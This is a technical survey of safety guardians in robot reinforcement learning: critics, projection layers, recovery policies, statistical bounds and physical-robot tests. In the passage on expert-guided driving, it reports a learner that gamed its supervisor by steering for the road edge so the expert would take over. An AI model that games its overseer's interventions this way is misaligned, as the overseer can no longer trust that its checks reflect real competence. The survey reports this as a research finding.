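Most actions are harmless, so even an accurate guardian can block far more safe actions than dangerous ones. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the guardian judges 95% of dangerous actions and 95% of safe actions correctly. Out of 100,000 actions, it blocks 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only about 2% of the actions it blocks are dangerous. A robot taking ten actions a second would have a safe action blocked every two seconds on average. For half of the blocked actions to be dangerous, the guardian would have to judge 99.9% of safe actions correctly.

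Designers can require several alarms in a row before the guardian intervenes, such as the six that trigger a guidewire retraction. This filters out brief errors but does little when the guardian keeps misjudging a situation, and waiting for six alarms uses up six steps of warning.

The rarity of dangerous actions also distorts training. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a guardian that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) shows that more data can't always solve this problem. In its example, a sensor reading lies between −1 and 1, and the robot fails if the reading plus unseen noise from the same range is at least 1. One run in eight fails. Even at the highest possible reading, the chance of failure is only 50%, so predicting "no failure" is always at least as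 accurate as predicting failure. The predictor with the fewest errors therefore misses every failure, even with infinite data.

The usual remedy for the rarity of dangerous examples is to give them more weight in the loss, as Robertshaw and colleagues did, or to show them more often. Lipton and colleagues filled half of every training batch with danger states. Both methods make the guardian overestimate the probability of danger. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous but half of the training examples are, training inflates the estimated odds of danger by a factor of 999. An output of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) then corresponds to a real risk of about 0.9%. The outputs still rank actions by danger, but designers have to convert them back to true probabilities or choose the threshold on data with realistic proportions.

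If the guardian's risk estimates are true probabilities, designers can calculate the threshold from how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the guardian should stop any action with a risk above 1 in 101, or about 1%. In practice, designers often try a few values. Srinivasan and colleagues did so in a simulation where the shortest route is a narrow bridge between two pits of lava. The agent took the long way round when the threshold was 0.05, but at 0.2 it crossed the bridge, even though random noise disturbed its movements.

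### When the guardian has too little data

A network outputs a risk estimate for any input, including those unlike anything in its training data. These inputs are often the most important ones for a guardian, because robots rarely visit places where they would be destroyed. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore provoked failures before the actual training, for instance by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. For the block task, they collected 20,000 steps, 363 of them with a violation. Using 1,000 steps also worked well, but performance dropped with fewer. They also trained two critics and used the higher risk estimate, so that an underestimate from one critic alone could not let an action through.

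Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, built the caution into the training loss:

loss = α · (average Q of recorded actions − average Q of the actor's actions) + squared error in the critic equation.

Minimising the first part raises the risk estimates for actions that the actor is currently likely to choose and lowers them for actions in the data. For actions in both groups, the two effects roughly cancel out. For actions that the actor is likely to choose but the data don't contain, the estimate rises, and α sets how much. When the estimate for a proposed action is above the threshold, the system draws new actions from the actor, up to 100 times. If none is below the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

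The threshold also adjusts automatically. It equals (1 − γ) · (χ − V), where χ is the failure rate the designers tolerate and V is the average number of failures per episode in the last round of training. If the agent has recently failed more often than allowed, the threshold becomes negative, and in effect the agent can only take the least risky action it finds.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure rate after each update is at most

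χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the error from estimating V on limited data, Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates risk, δ limits how much the actor may change per update, and ε_C is the largest effect that the actor's new choices have on expected failures in any state. A larger Δ lowers the bound. But with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 · ε_C. Since no failure rate can exceed 1, the bound then rules nothing out unless ε_C is tiny or Δ is large enough to offset this term.

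The experiments are stronger evidence. In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. But even with χ = 0 there were "quite a few failures", mostly early on, when the critic was still inaccurate. Failures became rarer after about 500 episodes.

A conservative critic combines danger and ignorance in a single number. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, separate the two. Their evidential critic outputs four numbers for each state and action. The first, m, gives the risk estimate. The other three, ν, α and β, describe how well the data support it, and the uncertainty is

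β / (ν · (α − 1)).

The number ν works roughly like a count of relevant observations, so ten times the evidence gives a tenth of the uncertainty. A network could make its uncertainty look low by outputting strong evidence everywhere. To prevent this, the training loss includes the penalty |z − m| · (2ν + α), where z is the training target, so an error in the estimate m is penalized more when the evidence is strong. The gate stops an action if either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its limit. Shithil and Liu set both limits in advance using 50 successful and 50 failed runs.

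One test suggests that the critic's uncertainty reflects a lack of training data, as intended. For a robot that plugs in a USB connector, the researchers trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 runs from a region with frequent failures. Its uncertainty on the same 50 test runs fell each time they added data. The usual alternative is to train an ensemble of several critics and use their disagreement as the uncertainty. On the robot, the ensemble took 8.2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.6 for the evidential critic.

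The guardian detected failures less reliably under unfamiliar conditions. In the USB task, it detected 82% of failing runs under familiar conditions and let 86% of successful runs pass without an alarm. When the researchers added distracting objects and changed the cable layout, it detected only 57% of failing runs, though it let 91% of successful ones pass. Under these new conditions, an ordinary critic detected 51% of failing runs and let 65% of successful ones pass. The gate with both limits also led to fewer unsafe events while the real robot was learning. However, the network learns to estimate its uncertainty from the same limited data it uses to estimate risk, and Shithil and Liu offer no guarantee for either estimate.

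Earlier, Fan and Li (2019), in *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*, used a statistical model whose error bars widen farther from the data. The model estimates whether the agent's expected future safety costs are improving from one step to the next, and it steers training without blocking actions. Its error bars hold with a chosen probability, but only if the true function is smooth enough and the noise stays within known limits. Both conditions would be hard to check for a complicated robot.

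### Bounds on the error rate

Farid and colleagues wanted a number that designers could rely on. They take a finished policy, run it in N random environments, such as rooms with different obstacles, and train a failure predictor on the results. Each run counts as a single data point, which is an error if the predictor gave no warning before a failure or raised an alarm during a success. A theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory, then limits the error rate in new environments. With probability at least 1 − δ,

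true error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

The method trains a probability distribution over predictors, and KL measures how far training has moved it from its starting point. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the added margin is at least 2.2 percentage points, and it grows with KL.

The main test used a drone that flies between obstacles and receives 20 depth images a second. The drone takes half a second to stop, so the predictor has to warn ten images ahead. In simulation, the bound on the error rate was 12.8% and the actual rate was 10.1%. In a harder setting with hidden obstacles, the bound was 15.4% and the actual rate was 12.5%. In 30 flights with a real drone, the predictor made three errors, all false alarms. To check whether an alarm was justified, the researchers flew the same course again without the predictor, which is rarely possible outside a test.

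A bound on all errors together can hide many misses if failures are rare, so Farid and colleagues also derived separate bounds for misses and false alarms. The bound on misses depends on the number of failures in the data, which severely limits it for good policies because they rarely fail. By a simple calculation, a guardian has to catch 59 failures out of 59 before we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in twenty. If the actor fails once in 1,000 runs, collecting 59 failures takes about 59,000 runs. Farid and colleagues give a 99.9% success rate as an example of where meaningful guarantees become difficult.

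The theorem also assumes that the training and new environments are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the policy stays fixed. The first assumption fails when a drone moves from an office to a forest, and the second fails while the actor is still learning. The bound applies to the average over many environments, so it doesn't limit the risk in any particular environment.

Conformal prediction, a related technique, needs less data and makes a slightly weaker assumption about it. However, its guarantee also averages over all the training sets the designers might have collected. In a toy example with a target of 5%, Farid and colleagues found that the predictors met the target on average, but many individual ones missed it. A designer usually has only one training set and can't tell whether the resulting predictor meets the target.

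### Remembering every mistake

A much simpler guardian, described in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, stores each catastrophic combination of state and action in a table and blocks it from then on. If the entries are correct, the guardian never blocks a safe action, and the agent never makes the same mistake twice. A fleet of cars can share the table, so that no car repeats a mistake another has made. If the table gets too large, a Bloom filter can replace it, a compact data structure that never loses an entry but occasionally causes the guardian to block a safe action.

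A list of past mistakes does not cover similar situations. A robot that has fallen from the left side of the top step can still fall from the right side, and with continuous sensor readings it will almost never be in exactly the same state again. The method therefore requires a limited number of distinct states and few enough mistakes to store. Someone must also identify the action that caused each failure, for example by replaying the run backwards in a simulator or by investigating it as experts do after a plane crash. A learned classifier can generalise to new situations, but it may raise false alarms or fail to block a known mistake. The paper suggests combining the two, using the list for known mistakes and the classifier for everything else.

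## What happens to the action, and to the actor, when the guardian intervenes?

After the guardian stops an action, the system still has to act, usually within a fraction of a second. It can pick another action from a list, correct the proposed action, hand control to a different controller, or mix the actor's action with that controller's. The intervention also affects learning, because the actor's training data then contain results of actions it did not choose.

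### Masking and projection

Suppose the staircase robot can only drive forward, turn right or brake, and the actor gives these actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the guardian blocks driving forward, masking removes that option and rescales the probabilities of the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Masking requires few enough actions for the guardian to check each one. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of safe learning methods for driving, notes that masking doesn't work for continuous actions such as a steering angle.

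For continuous actions, designers often use projection, which replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, found a version that takes three lines of code. It keeps a safety signal c, such as the temperature in a data centre, below a limit C. A small neural network estimates from the state how strongly the signal responds to each part of the action. With these sensitivities g, the predicted signal after action a is

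c′ ≈ c + g · a.

Suppose the signal is at 0.8, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the limit is 1.0. The actor proposes a = 1, which would bring the signal to 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. That is 0.3 too high, so the safety layer lowers the action by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The system executes a = 0.4, and the predicted signal is exactly 1.0. A proposal of 0.2 would have gone through unchanged. If the action has several parts, such as speed and steering, the formula is

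a* = a − λg, with λ = max(0, (c + g · a − C) / (g · g)).

It changes most the parts that have the largest effect on the signal. If steering has no effect, the layer corrects only the speed.

The formula can enforce only one limit at a time. If an action would break several, the formula corrects for the one with the largest λ, and the corrected action may still break another. Dalal and colleagues argue that an agent avoiding obstacles usually has only one closest obstacle, and corners caused no trouble in their tests. For systems with many overlapping limits, designers can use a general solver, which is slower.

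The tests used a simulated ball that follows a target and a spaceship that flies to one. For each of four tasks, the researchers first trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions. Agents with the safety layer then never broke a limit in ten training runs per task. Penalising agents for going near the walls worked much worse. The researchers tried starting the penalty at six different distances, and a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at each one. In the spaceship tasks, only agents with the safety layer learned to reach the target. The set-up favoured the safety layer, since touching a wall ended the episode and unprotected agents seldom got far enough to earn a reward.

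Dalal and colleagues also found that better predictions don't necessarily make a better guardian. They collected data in two ways, either repeating one random action throughout each episode or choosing a new random action at every step. With repeated actions, the network predicted the signal more accurately, but the safety layer performed worse. They concluded that the variety of the data mattered more than the prediction error.

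The safety layer predicts only one step ahead, which is a problem for anything with momentum. The researchers therefore set the limit 0.05 in front of the walls, in a corridor of width 1. A faster spaceship would need a larger margin, which the method doesn't calculate.

Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, replaced the formula with a second learned policy, the editor, which receives the state and the proposed action and outputs a correction. The editor learns from a safety critic, so it can change course well before the agent reaches a state with no escape. Its training penalises a correction only by the expected reward it loses, not by its distance from the proposed action, so a car may swerve widely around an obstacle if this loses no reward. In simulations with many obstacles, violations fell to about one in 2,000 steps, but the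 editor starts with no information about danger, so violations are unavoidable early in training.

### Handing over or sharing control

One corrected action is often not enough to save a robot that is about to fall over. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a recovery policy takes over whenever a simulated walking robot's body tilts or sinks too far, and keeps control until the robot is back in the safe region. Recovery took an average of 5 steps for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a plane; about 20 for Go1, a model of a commercial robot dog; and 159 for Ant, which has four legs and an unreliable recovery policy.

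A hand-over requires a recovery policy that can cope with the states in which the actor leaves the robot. On Walker2D, a two-legged walker, inadequate recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as ordinary training without recovery. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing the recovery policy before training the actor, by starting it in states that would otherwise end in a fall and counting how often it saves the robot. In the Walker2D experiments, this count predicted how well the policy would do alongside an actor, but the reward from the policy's own training did not.

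Blending executes a weighted average of two actions instead of switching between them. In the method of Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, the executed action is

a = β · a_safe + (1 − β) · a_actor.

If the safe controller brakes fully (−1), the actor accelerates fully (+1) and the safe controller's weight, β, is 0.9, the blended action is −0.8. A network sets β separately for each state. It starts close to 1 everywhere and falls where the actor's actions are expected to earn more reward. Blending requires an estimated model of the system because the safe controller uses one to plan several steps ahead, but the model can be rough. In simulations, training stayed safe even when the model's parameters differed from the real ones by more than 60%.

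Unlike switching, averaging can combine two safe actions into an unsafe one. If one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the average goes straight into it. Also, β is trained to maximise expected reward, so danger reduces the actor's influence only if the reward reflects that danger.

The simplest fallback is to stop or do nothing, which requires no second controller. Whether this is safe depends on the machine. In the ball tasks of Dalal and colleagues, the action sets the ball's velocity, so a zero action stops the ball. In their spaceship tasks, the action sets the thrust, and a spaceship with its engines off drifts on into the wall. A drone that switches off its motors falls, a walking robot that freezes mid-stride falls over, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a collision. All of these machines need a fallback that keeps controlling them.

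### Which action to store

Suppose the staircase robot's actor proposes driving forward and the guardian brakes instead. The robot stays where it is and receives a reward of −0.1. The learning algorithm must store this experience with either the proposed action or the executed one.

If the learning algorithm records the guardian's braking instead of the actor's proposal to drive forward, it learns correctly what braking does, but nothing about driving forward there. It then estimates the value of driving forward from other parts of the room, where driving forward usually brings the robot closer to the door. That estimate may stay high, in which case the actor will keep proposing the blocked action.

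If the algorithm records driving forward, it learns that driving forward at this spot leaves the robot standing still and loses 0.1. This accurately describes how the robot behaves with the guardian, though not what its motors would do without it, and it gives the actor a reason to try turning right. The actor still doesn't learn that driving forward would end in a fall. To teach it that, designers have to add a penalty for triggering the guardian, as Phan and colleagues did for the pendulum.

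Zhang and colleagues store both the proposed and the executed action in their version of Recovery RL. They train the actor on the proposed action and the recovery policy on the executed one. They consider this important because the actor may otherwise keep proposing the same unsafe actions.

### Many proposals, one result

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025, revised 2026), Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues compare two ways of training an actor with a projection filter. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm works with the proposed actions and needs no changes. The second treats the filter as the actor's last layer. The critic, the network that estimates future reward, then evaluates the executed actions, and the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. The researchers prove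 that the best achievable reward is the same either way, but an actor may get closer to it with one method than with the other.

They call this difficulty *action aliasing*. In the safety-layer example, the largest permitted action was 0.4, so the layer replaces proposals of 0.5, 1 and 3 with 0.4, and all three lead to the same next state and reward. If the best action is 0.2, an actor that proposes 1 should lower its proposal, but lowering it to 0.9 changes nothing, so the actor gets no indication that it should.

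The learning signal disappears in a different place in each version. Many actor-critic methods improve the actor by following the slope of the critic's estimate. With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic gives the same value to every proposal above 0.4, so its slope there is zero. With the filter in the actor, the update for an actor with parameters θ contains the slope of the filter as an additional factor:

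change in θ ∝ (slope of critic) × (slope of filter) × (slope of actor).

The filter's slope is 1 below 0.4 and 0 above it, so the product is zero for any blocked proposal. When actions have several parts, the signal vanishes only in the direction in which the filter pushes the action back, so the actor can still learn to move along the edge of the permitted region. At a corner, where several limits apply at once, the signal vanishes in more directions.

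Markgraf and colleagues expected the problem to be worse with the filter in the actor, because the filter's slope is then exactly zero. A learned critic always has some error, which can leave a slope that happens to help. They tested this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles to a goal, and heating a building cheaply. They trained seven agents for each method.

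For TD3, whose actor outputs a single action per state, the results mostly matched the prediction. Treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better than treating it as part of the actor on three tasks, partly because some runs with the filter in the actor never converged. The two versions performed about equally on the pendulum. For A2C, whose actor chooses actions at random and whose critic evaluates only states, the researchers proved that both versions make identical updates, and both gave the same results in tests.

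The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w · (proposed action − executed action)².

With w = 1, the penalty is 0.36 when the filter changes a proposal of 1 to 0.4, and 0.25 when it changes 0.9 to 0.4. The penalty therefore encourages the actor to move back towards the permitted region. Designers subtract it from the reward when the filter is part of the environment. This would not help when the filter is part of the actor, because the filter's zero slope would cancel the penalty's effect too. Earlier researchers instead added the penalty directly to the actor's training loss, but this can only push proposals to the edge of the permitted region, and it doesn't account for later interventions. Markgraf and colleagues trained a second critic to predict all future penalties for each proposal.

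Both remedies for the filter in the actor improved TD3 on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better on the two balancing tasks and on heating, where good actions often lie well inside the permitted region, while the simpler loss did better on navigation, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. On every task, at least one of the two matched or beat the environment version with a penalty. But training took 3 to 12 times as long because every update requires differentiating through the projection.

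These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method, and the choice of weight can matter. On the pendulum, large weights made the environment version much worse. For A2C, the penalties helped considerably on the balancing tasks but slightly reduced performance on navigation. A penalty for corrections also discourages the actor from going near any action the guardian blocks, including those it blocks by mistake.

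### Learning next to a recovery policy

A recovery policy that takes over for many steps causes a different problem for algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from the actor's own recent behaviour. PPO makes actions more probable if they led to more reward than expected. If PPO treats the recovery policy's actions as the actor's own, it updates the actor based on the results of actions the actor didn't choose.

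The standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each action by its probability under the actor divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. But many recovery policies always choose the same action in a given state. For continuous actions, such a policy has no probability density to divide by, so the weight is undefined.

Daneshmand and colleagues avoid the division. The probability of a whole run is a product of the actor's choices, the recovery policy's choices and the environment's responses. Only the actor's choices depend on its parameters θ, so everything else drops out when the algorithm differentiates the logarithm of this product:

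gradient = E[ R · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], summed only over steps at which the actor was in control.

R is the total reward of the run, including reward received during and after recovery. The actor therefore learns from the consequences of a hand-over without treating the recovery policy's actions as its own. The formula is exact for the reward the actor earns with its recovery policy in place, though PPO's usual approximations still apply in practice.

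To compare the new gradient with importance sampling, the researchers also tested a recovery policy that chooses at random. They capped the importance weights at 10 to limit their variance. On Ant, training reached a reward of 1,325 with the new gradient and 793 with importance sampling. On HalfCheetah there was no clear difference.

On Ant, though, the corrected gradient alone did worse than a version that wrongly treated the recovery steps as the actor's own. It earned 222 points with about 50,000 falls, compared with 1,364 points and about 4,500 falls. Most of the improvement came from another component, which trains the actor to imitate the recovery policy, but only in recoveries that succeeded. The researchers call this restriction an outcome gate. With all components, the agent earned 2,698 points and fell 866 times.

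They then examined the states in which the actor handed over control on Ant. They restarted the same recovery policy from every hand-over recorded in one training run with the gated imitation and one without it. The robot survived 91.3% of hand-overs with the gated imitation and 70.4% without it. The actor also handed over less often, 16,366 times compared with 35,150, so about 1,400 recoveries failed instead of 10,400. Since the recovery policy was identical, the difference must come from the states in which the actor handed over. Daneshmand and colleagues caution that this is a single run of each version, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the gap.

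The headline results count falls during the actor's training and leave out the falls it took to train the recovery policy:

| Robot | Falls with ordinary PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 |

Without the last column, SafeExplorer reduces falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21. With it, the factors are 21, 2.0 and 2.8, as the researchers themselves report. The larger factors are fair if a recovery policy already exists or many training runs share one. A method that only limits the expected number of falls, without any recovery policy, did about as well on Ant by this measure, with 838 falls, but earned less than half the reward.

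### Taking the guardian away

An actor that has trained with a guardian may depend on it. To measure this, Daneshmand and colleagues regularly tested their actors with the recovery policy switched off. These are the averages over ten runs near the end of training:

| Robot | Steps under recovery control | Reward with recovery | Reward without | Falls per episode without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0% | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0.00 |
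| Ant | 0.0% | 2,906 | 2,912 | 0.12 |
| Go1 | 4.8% | 5,384 | 4,800 | 0.39 |

HalfCheetah no longer needed its guardian. Without the guardian, Go1 lost 11% of its reward and fell in roughly two of every five episodes. Ant's intervention rate had dropped to zero after rounding, and its reward was the same with and without recovery, yet without recovery it still fell in about one of every eight episodes. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a guardian can prevent an occasional serious accident while barely affecting the average. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend keeping the recovery policy on permanently.

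They also derive a limit on how much reward an actor can lose when it has to manage alone. If rewards lie between −r and r, the difference is at most

2r · b / (1 − γ)²,

where b is the share of time, discounted by γ, that the actor alone would spend outside the safe region. With r = 10 and γ = 0.99, this is 200,000 · b. For Go1, b was about 0.03, which gives a limit of 6,400, more than the robot's entire reward. The measured loss was 584. The formula does show that an actor becomes less dependent by learning to stay in the safe region unaided, but it sets no limit on the number of falls.

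Several training methods aim at this, including penalties for corrections and gated imitation. In a separate test with a larger safe region and no recovery, Ant actors trained with the full method earned 3,124 points, while those trained without the imitation earned 433. Daneshmand and colleagues also start with a very small safe region and enlarge it steadily, so the recovery policy intervenes constantly at first and less over time. On HalfCheetah, this led to 15 falls, compared with 1,400 to 5,000 with a fixed-size region. On Go1, however, a fixed region of half the final size did about as well, with fewer falls.

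Adding a guardian to an actor that is already trained causes the reverse problem. Yu and colleagues note that a safety editor changes what the actor's actions do, so the actor's old policy may no longer be the best one. If the staircase robot learned its route without a guardian, it may keep driving towards the edge and braking there, when a small detour would get it to the door. They advise training the actor further after adding the editor, but leave testing this to future work.

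## What have tests on robots and vehicles shown?

SafeExplorer tested its walking robots only in a simulator, where they could fall thousands of times. Tests on physical robots are rarer and much smaller. In one, a guardian reduced unsafe events from 56 to 15 per three-hour training session, and the robot also became better at its task. Studies count failures so differently that their numbers are hard to compare.

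### Simulated obstacles and a simulated quadruped

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks. In four, the agent steered around obstacles or through a maze, in one case using only camera images. In the other two, a gripper had to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours. The simulator recorded every collision or toppled block as a failure and ended the run. The researchers compared Recovery RL with an agent that ignored safety and with five methods that build safety into the actor's own training. They trained ten agents per method. Four of the five safety methods used the same safety critic, trained on the same recorded failures, so the comparison mostly shows how best to use a critic.

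They scored each method by

(successes + 1) / (failures + 1),

counted over the whole of training. Recovery RL's score was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. This score is very sensitive when failures are rare. An agent with 100 successes and no failures scores 101, and a single failure halves that to 50.5. An agent with 10 successes and no failures scores 11, which beats 100 successes with 10 failures. The separate counts are more informative. Recovery RL was among the safest methods on every task and usually among the most successful, but when the block task included a moving obstacle, another method succeeded more often.

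Thananjeyan and colleagues tested two versions of the recovery policy. One planned several steps ahead with a learned model of the environment, and the other directly chose the action that the critic rated safest. The planning version did much better on the block tasks, which the researchers suspect is because planning makes up for some of the critic's errors. They also found that training the critic and the recovery policy on recorded failures beforehand helped far more than updating them later.

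Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, replaced the learned critic with limits set by hand. A recovery policy takes over when a four-legged robot's body is too high or too low, tilts too far, or moves sideways or rolls too fast. The actor gets control back only if an approximate physics model predicts that its next movements would stay within the limits.

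On four simulated tasks, with five training runs each, this method led to 48.6% fewer falls on average than the methods it was compared with, and its rewards were similar or better. These are some of the results for the "catwalk", in which the robot learns to walk with its left and right feet close together:

| Method | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
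| Look-ahead of 0.16 seconds | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Look-ahead of 0.32 seconds | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Looking 0.32 seconds ahead prevented 63% of the falls and reduced the reward by about 6%. Tightening the limits was a much worse trade-off. Halving the permitted sideways speed and roll rate reduced falls only from 335 to 275, while the reward dropped from 1,575 to 677.

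Recovery RL intervened most often and still allowed the most falls. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its critic, which they pretrained on a policy that tried to fall as often as possible. A critic's estimates depend on the policy that acts next, so this one probably overestimated the danger for an actor trying to stay upright. The result is weak evidence against learned critics in general.

### An instructor for a simulated car

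In expert-guided policy optimization (EGPO), the guardian is an expert driver with a switch that gives the expert control when the learner proposes an action the expert would be unlikely to take. Peng and colleagues trained their learners in 100 driving-simulator scenes for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, then tested them without the guardian in 50 new scenes. Each collision added 1 to the cost. For the learners, the table shows averages over five training runs.

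| Driver | Reached the destination | Cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| Offline reinforcement learning from recordings of the expert | 72% | 0.24 |
| Imitation of the same recordings | 57% | 0.13 |
| Limit on expected cost, no guardian | 65% | 2.21 |

EGPO nearly matched the expert's success rate with less than half as many safety violations. The imitator was even safer, partly because it drove at an average of 15 kilometres per hour, compared with 28 for EGPO. Violations per drive are therefore hard to interpret without speed and success rate.

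Peng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the limit on interventions, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road so that the expert would take over, and it never reached its destination in tests without the expert. When a hand-written rule triggered takeovers based on the distance to other cars and the road's edge, the success rate was only 57%. Weaker experts, which reached the destination in 60% or 30% of their own tests, led to more collisions during training and worse learners.

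The researchers derived a bound that ties the danger during training to the expert's own errors:

V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) · [1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)].

V is the expected number of unsafe actions, discounted by γ, and ε is the highest probability, in any state, that the expert acts unsafely. The switch lets an action through if its probability under the expert's policy is at least η, and K measures the largest set of actions that can pass. Suppose ε is 0.001, γ is 0.99, η is 0.05 and K is 1. The bound on V is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 when the expert drives alone. When the learner drives, it is 0.1 × (1 + 20 + 99) = 12, which is 120 times as high.

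The assumption about the expert is also demanding because it has to hold in every state, including those that only a bad driver gets into, such as sliding sideways towards a barrier. The proof also treats the learner's probability of any action as at most 1, which is true for discrete actions. But steering is continuous, and a probability density can be far above 1, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to the cars in the experiment.

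Collisions during training were close to zero, but that count excludes the expert's own training. The expert learned to drive by reinforcement learning in the same simulator, using batches of 160,000 steps, so a single batch was almost as long as the learner's entire training. In a small trial on one simulated map, a human supervised instead, and the learner reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps with a total training cost of 6. Two methods without a guardian trained for 200,000 and 185,000 steps and had total costs of 285 and 453. Much of that difference comes from the shorter training, since the supervised learner's cost per step was about three to six times lower.

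### Learning on physical robots

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on a da Vinci research robot, a surgical system with delicate, cable-driven arms. The robot had to move the tip of an instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. It used images from an overhead camera, and a neural network detected collisions from its joint readings. The researchers trained each method three times. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to failures was about three times that of the next best method, but they compared it with only two others in this test, one that ignored safety and one that limited expected cost.

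When the guardian failed in the simulated block task without a moving obstacle, the recovery policy had usually already taken over. Before the collisions on the physical surgical robot, it never had, which means the critic had missed the danger every time. Preventing those collisions would have required a critic that could detect danger in the images, rather than a better recovery policy.

Yang and colleagues trained a 12.7-kilogram robot dog on three tasks. For these tests, they used a conventional controller as the fallback because it worked better on the real robot than the recovery policy they had trained in simulation. Planning ahead took too much computing power, so the fallback kept control for one second each time it took over.

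| Task | Training data collected | Falls | Time under recovery control, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | 20% to almost 0% |
| Catwalk | 29 minutes | 0 | Started at 6.8% |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | 82.5% to 67.5% |

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, a blog post by the lead author (Yang, 2022), gives the exact number of falls. The robot learned to walk using 34% less energy than its standard gait and to place its feet 41% closer together. The balancing task was much harder. Although the actor had already practised it in simulation, the fallback was still in control about two thirds of the time at the end.

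Zero falls in 74 minutes is impressive for a robot that is learning to walk, but it is a short test. If falls came at a constant rate, the result would be compatible with one every 25 minutes. The researchers had also adjusted the trigger limits on the real robot beforehand, while it made random movements, and the table does not count any falls from that stage. They did not train the other methods to completion on the robot. Most could not collect ten runs without a fall. Recovery RL completed its first round of the catwalk task without a fall, but its recovery policy was in control 75.6% of the time, so learning would have taken much longer.

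SEVI, the system with the evidential critic, has the most informative physical test of the three. Shithil and Liu had a robot arm pick up a USB connector and plug it into a computer's motherboard. They counted entering a forbidden area or pressing too hard as unsafe, and people labelled the training data by marking when each failure began. For each method, they ran three three-hour training sessions and tested the policy from each on 50 insertions.

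| Method | Unsafe events per session | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Ordinary safety critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI with a limit on risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI with limits on risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

The last three methods used the same recovery policy, learned from 200 human demonstrations of how to get out of trouble, so the differences in their results must come from the critic and the gate. When the gate only limited risk, the evidential critic did about as well as an ordinary one. Nearly all of the improvement came from also blocking actions that the critic had too little data to judge.

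The extra caution didn't slow the robot down. In a representative session, it took 7.6 seconds to complete an insertion after 175 minutes of training, while the robot with the ordinary critic took 11.4 seconds. Changing both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 5%, so they didn't need to be exact.

The results are also mixed on which action to store after an intervention. Recovery RL rarely succeeded at the block task unless the actor learned from its own proposals instead of the actions that replaced them. SEVI stores the replacement actions, and its actor still learned well. Its 50 demonstrations of successful insertions may have helped, because they showed the actor what to do instead.

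SEVI's advantage was smaller in simulation, where Shithil and Liu trained five agents per method. Compared with the ordinary critic, SEVI reduced unsafe events by 30%, from 220 to 154, when the robot pulled a block out of a stack, but by only 13%, from 358 to 310, when it put a nut on a peg. The nut task can go wrong while the robot grasps, carries or fits the nut. The critic detected only 66% of failing runs in this task, and 48% when the researchers changed the positions of the nut and the peg.

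### Robots that follow written instructions

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, large networks that receive camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Ghaleb, Allahloh and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift*, added a guardian to such a model without retraining it for safety. The guardian estimates the probability that the task will fail if the model carries on. If the probability is below 20%, the model continues. Between 20% and 50%, the robot pauses and looks again. Above 50%, a conventional motion planner takes over.

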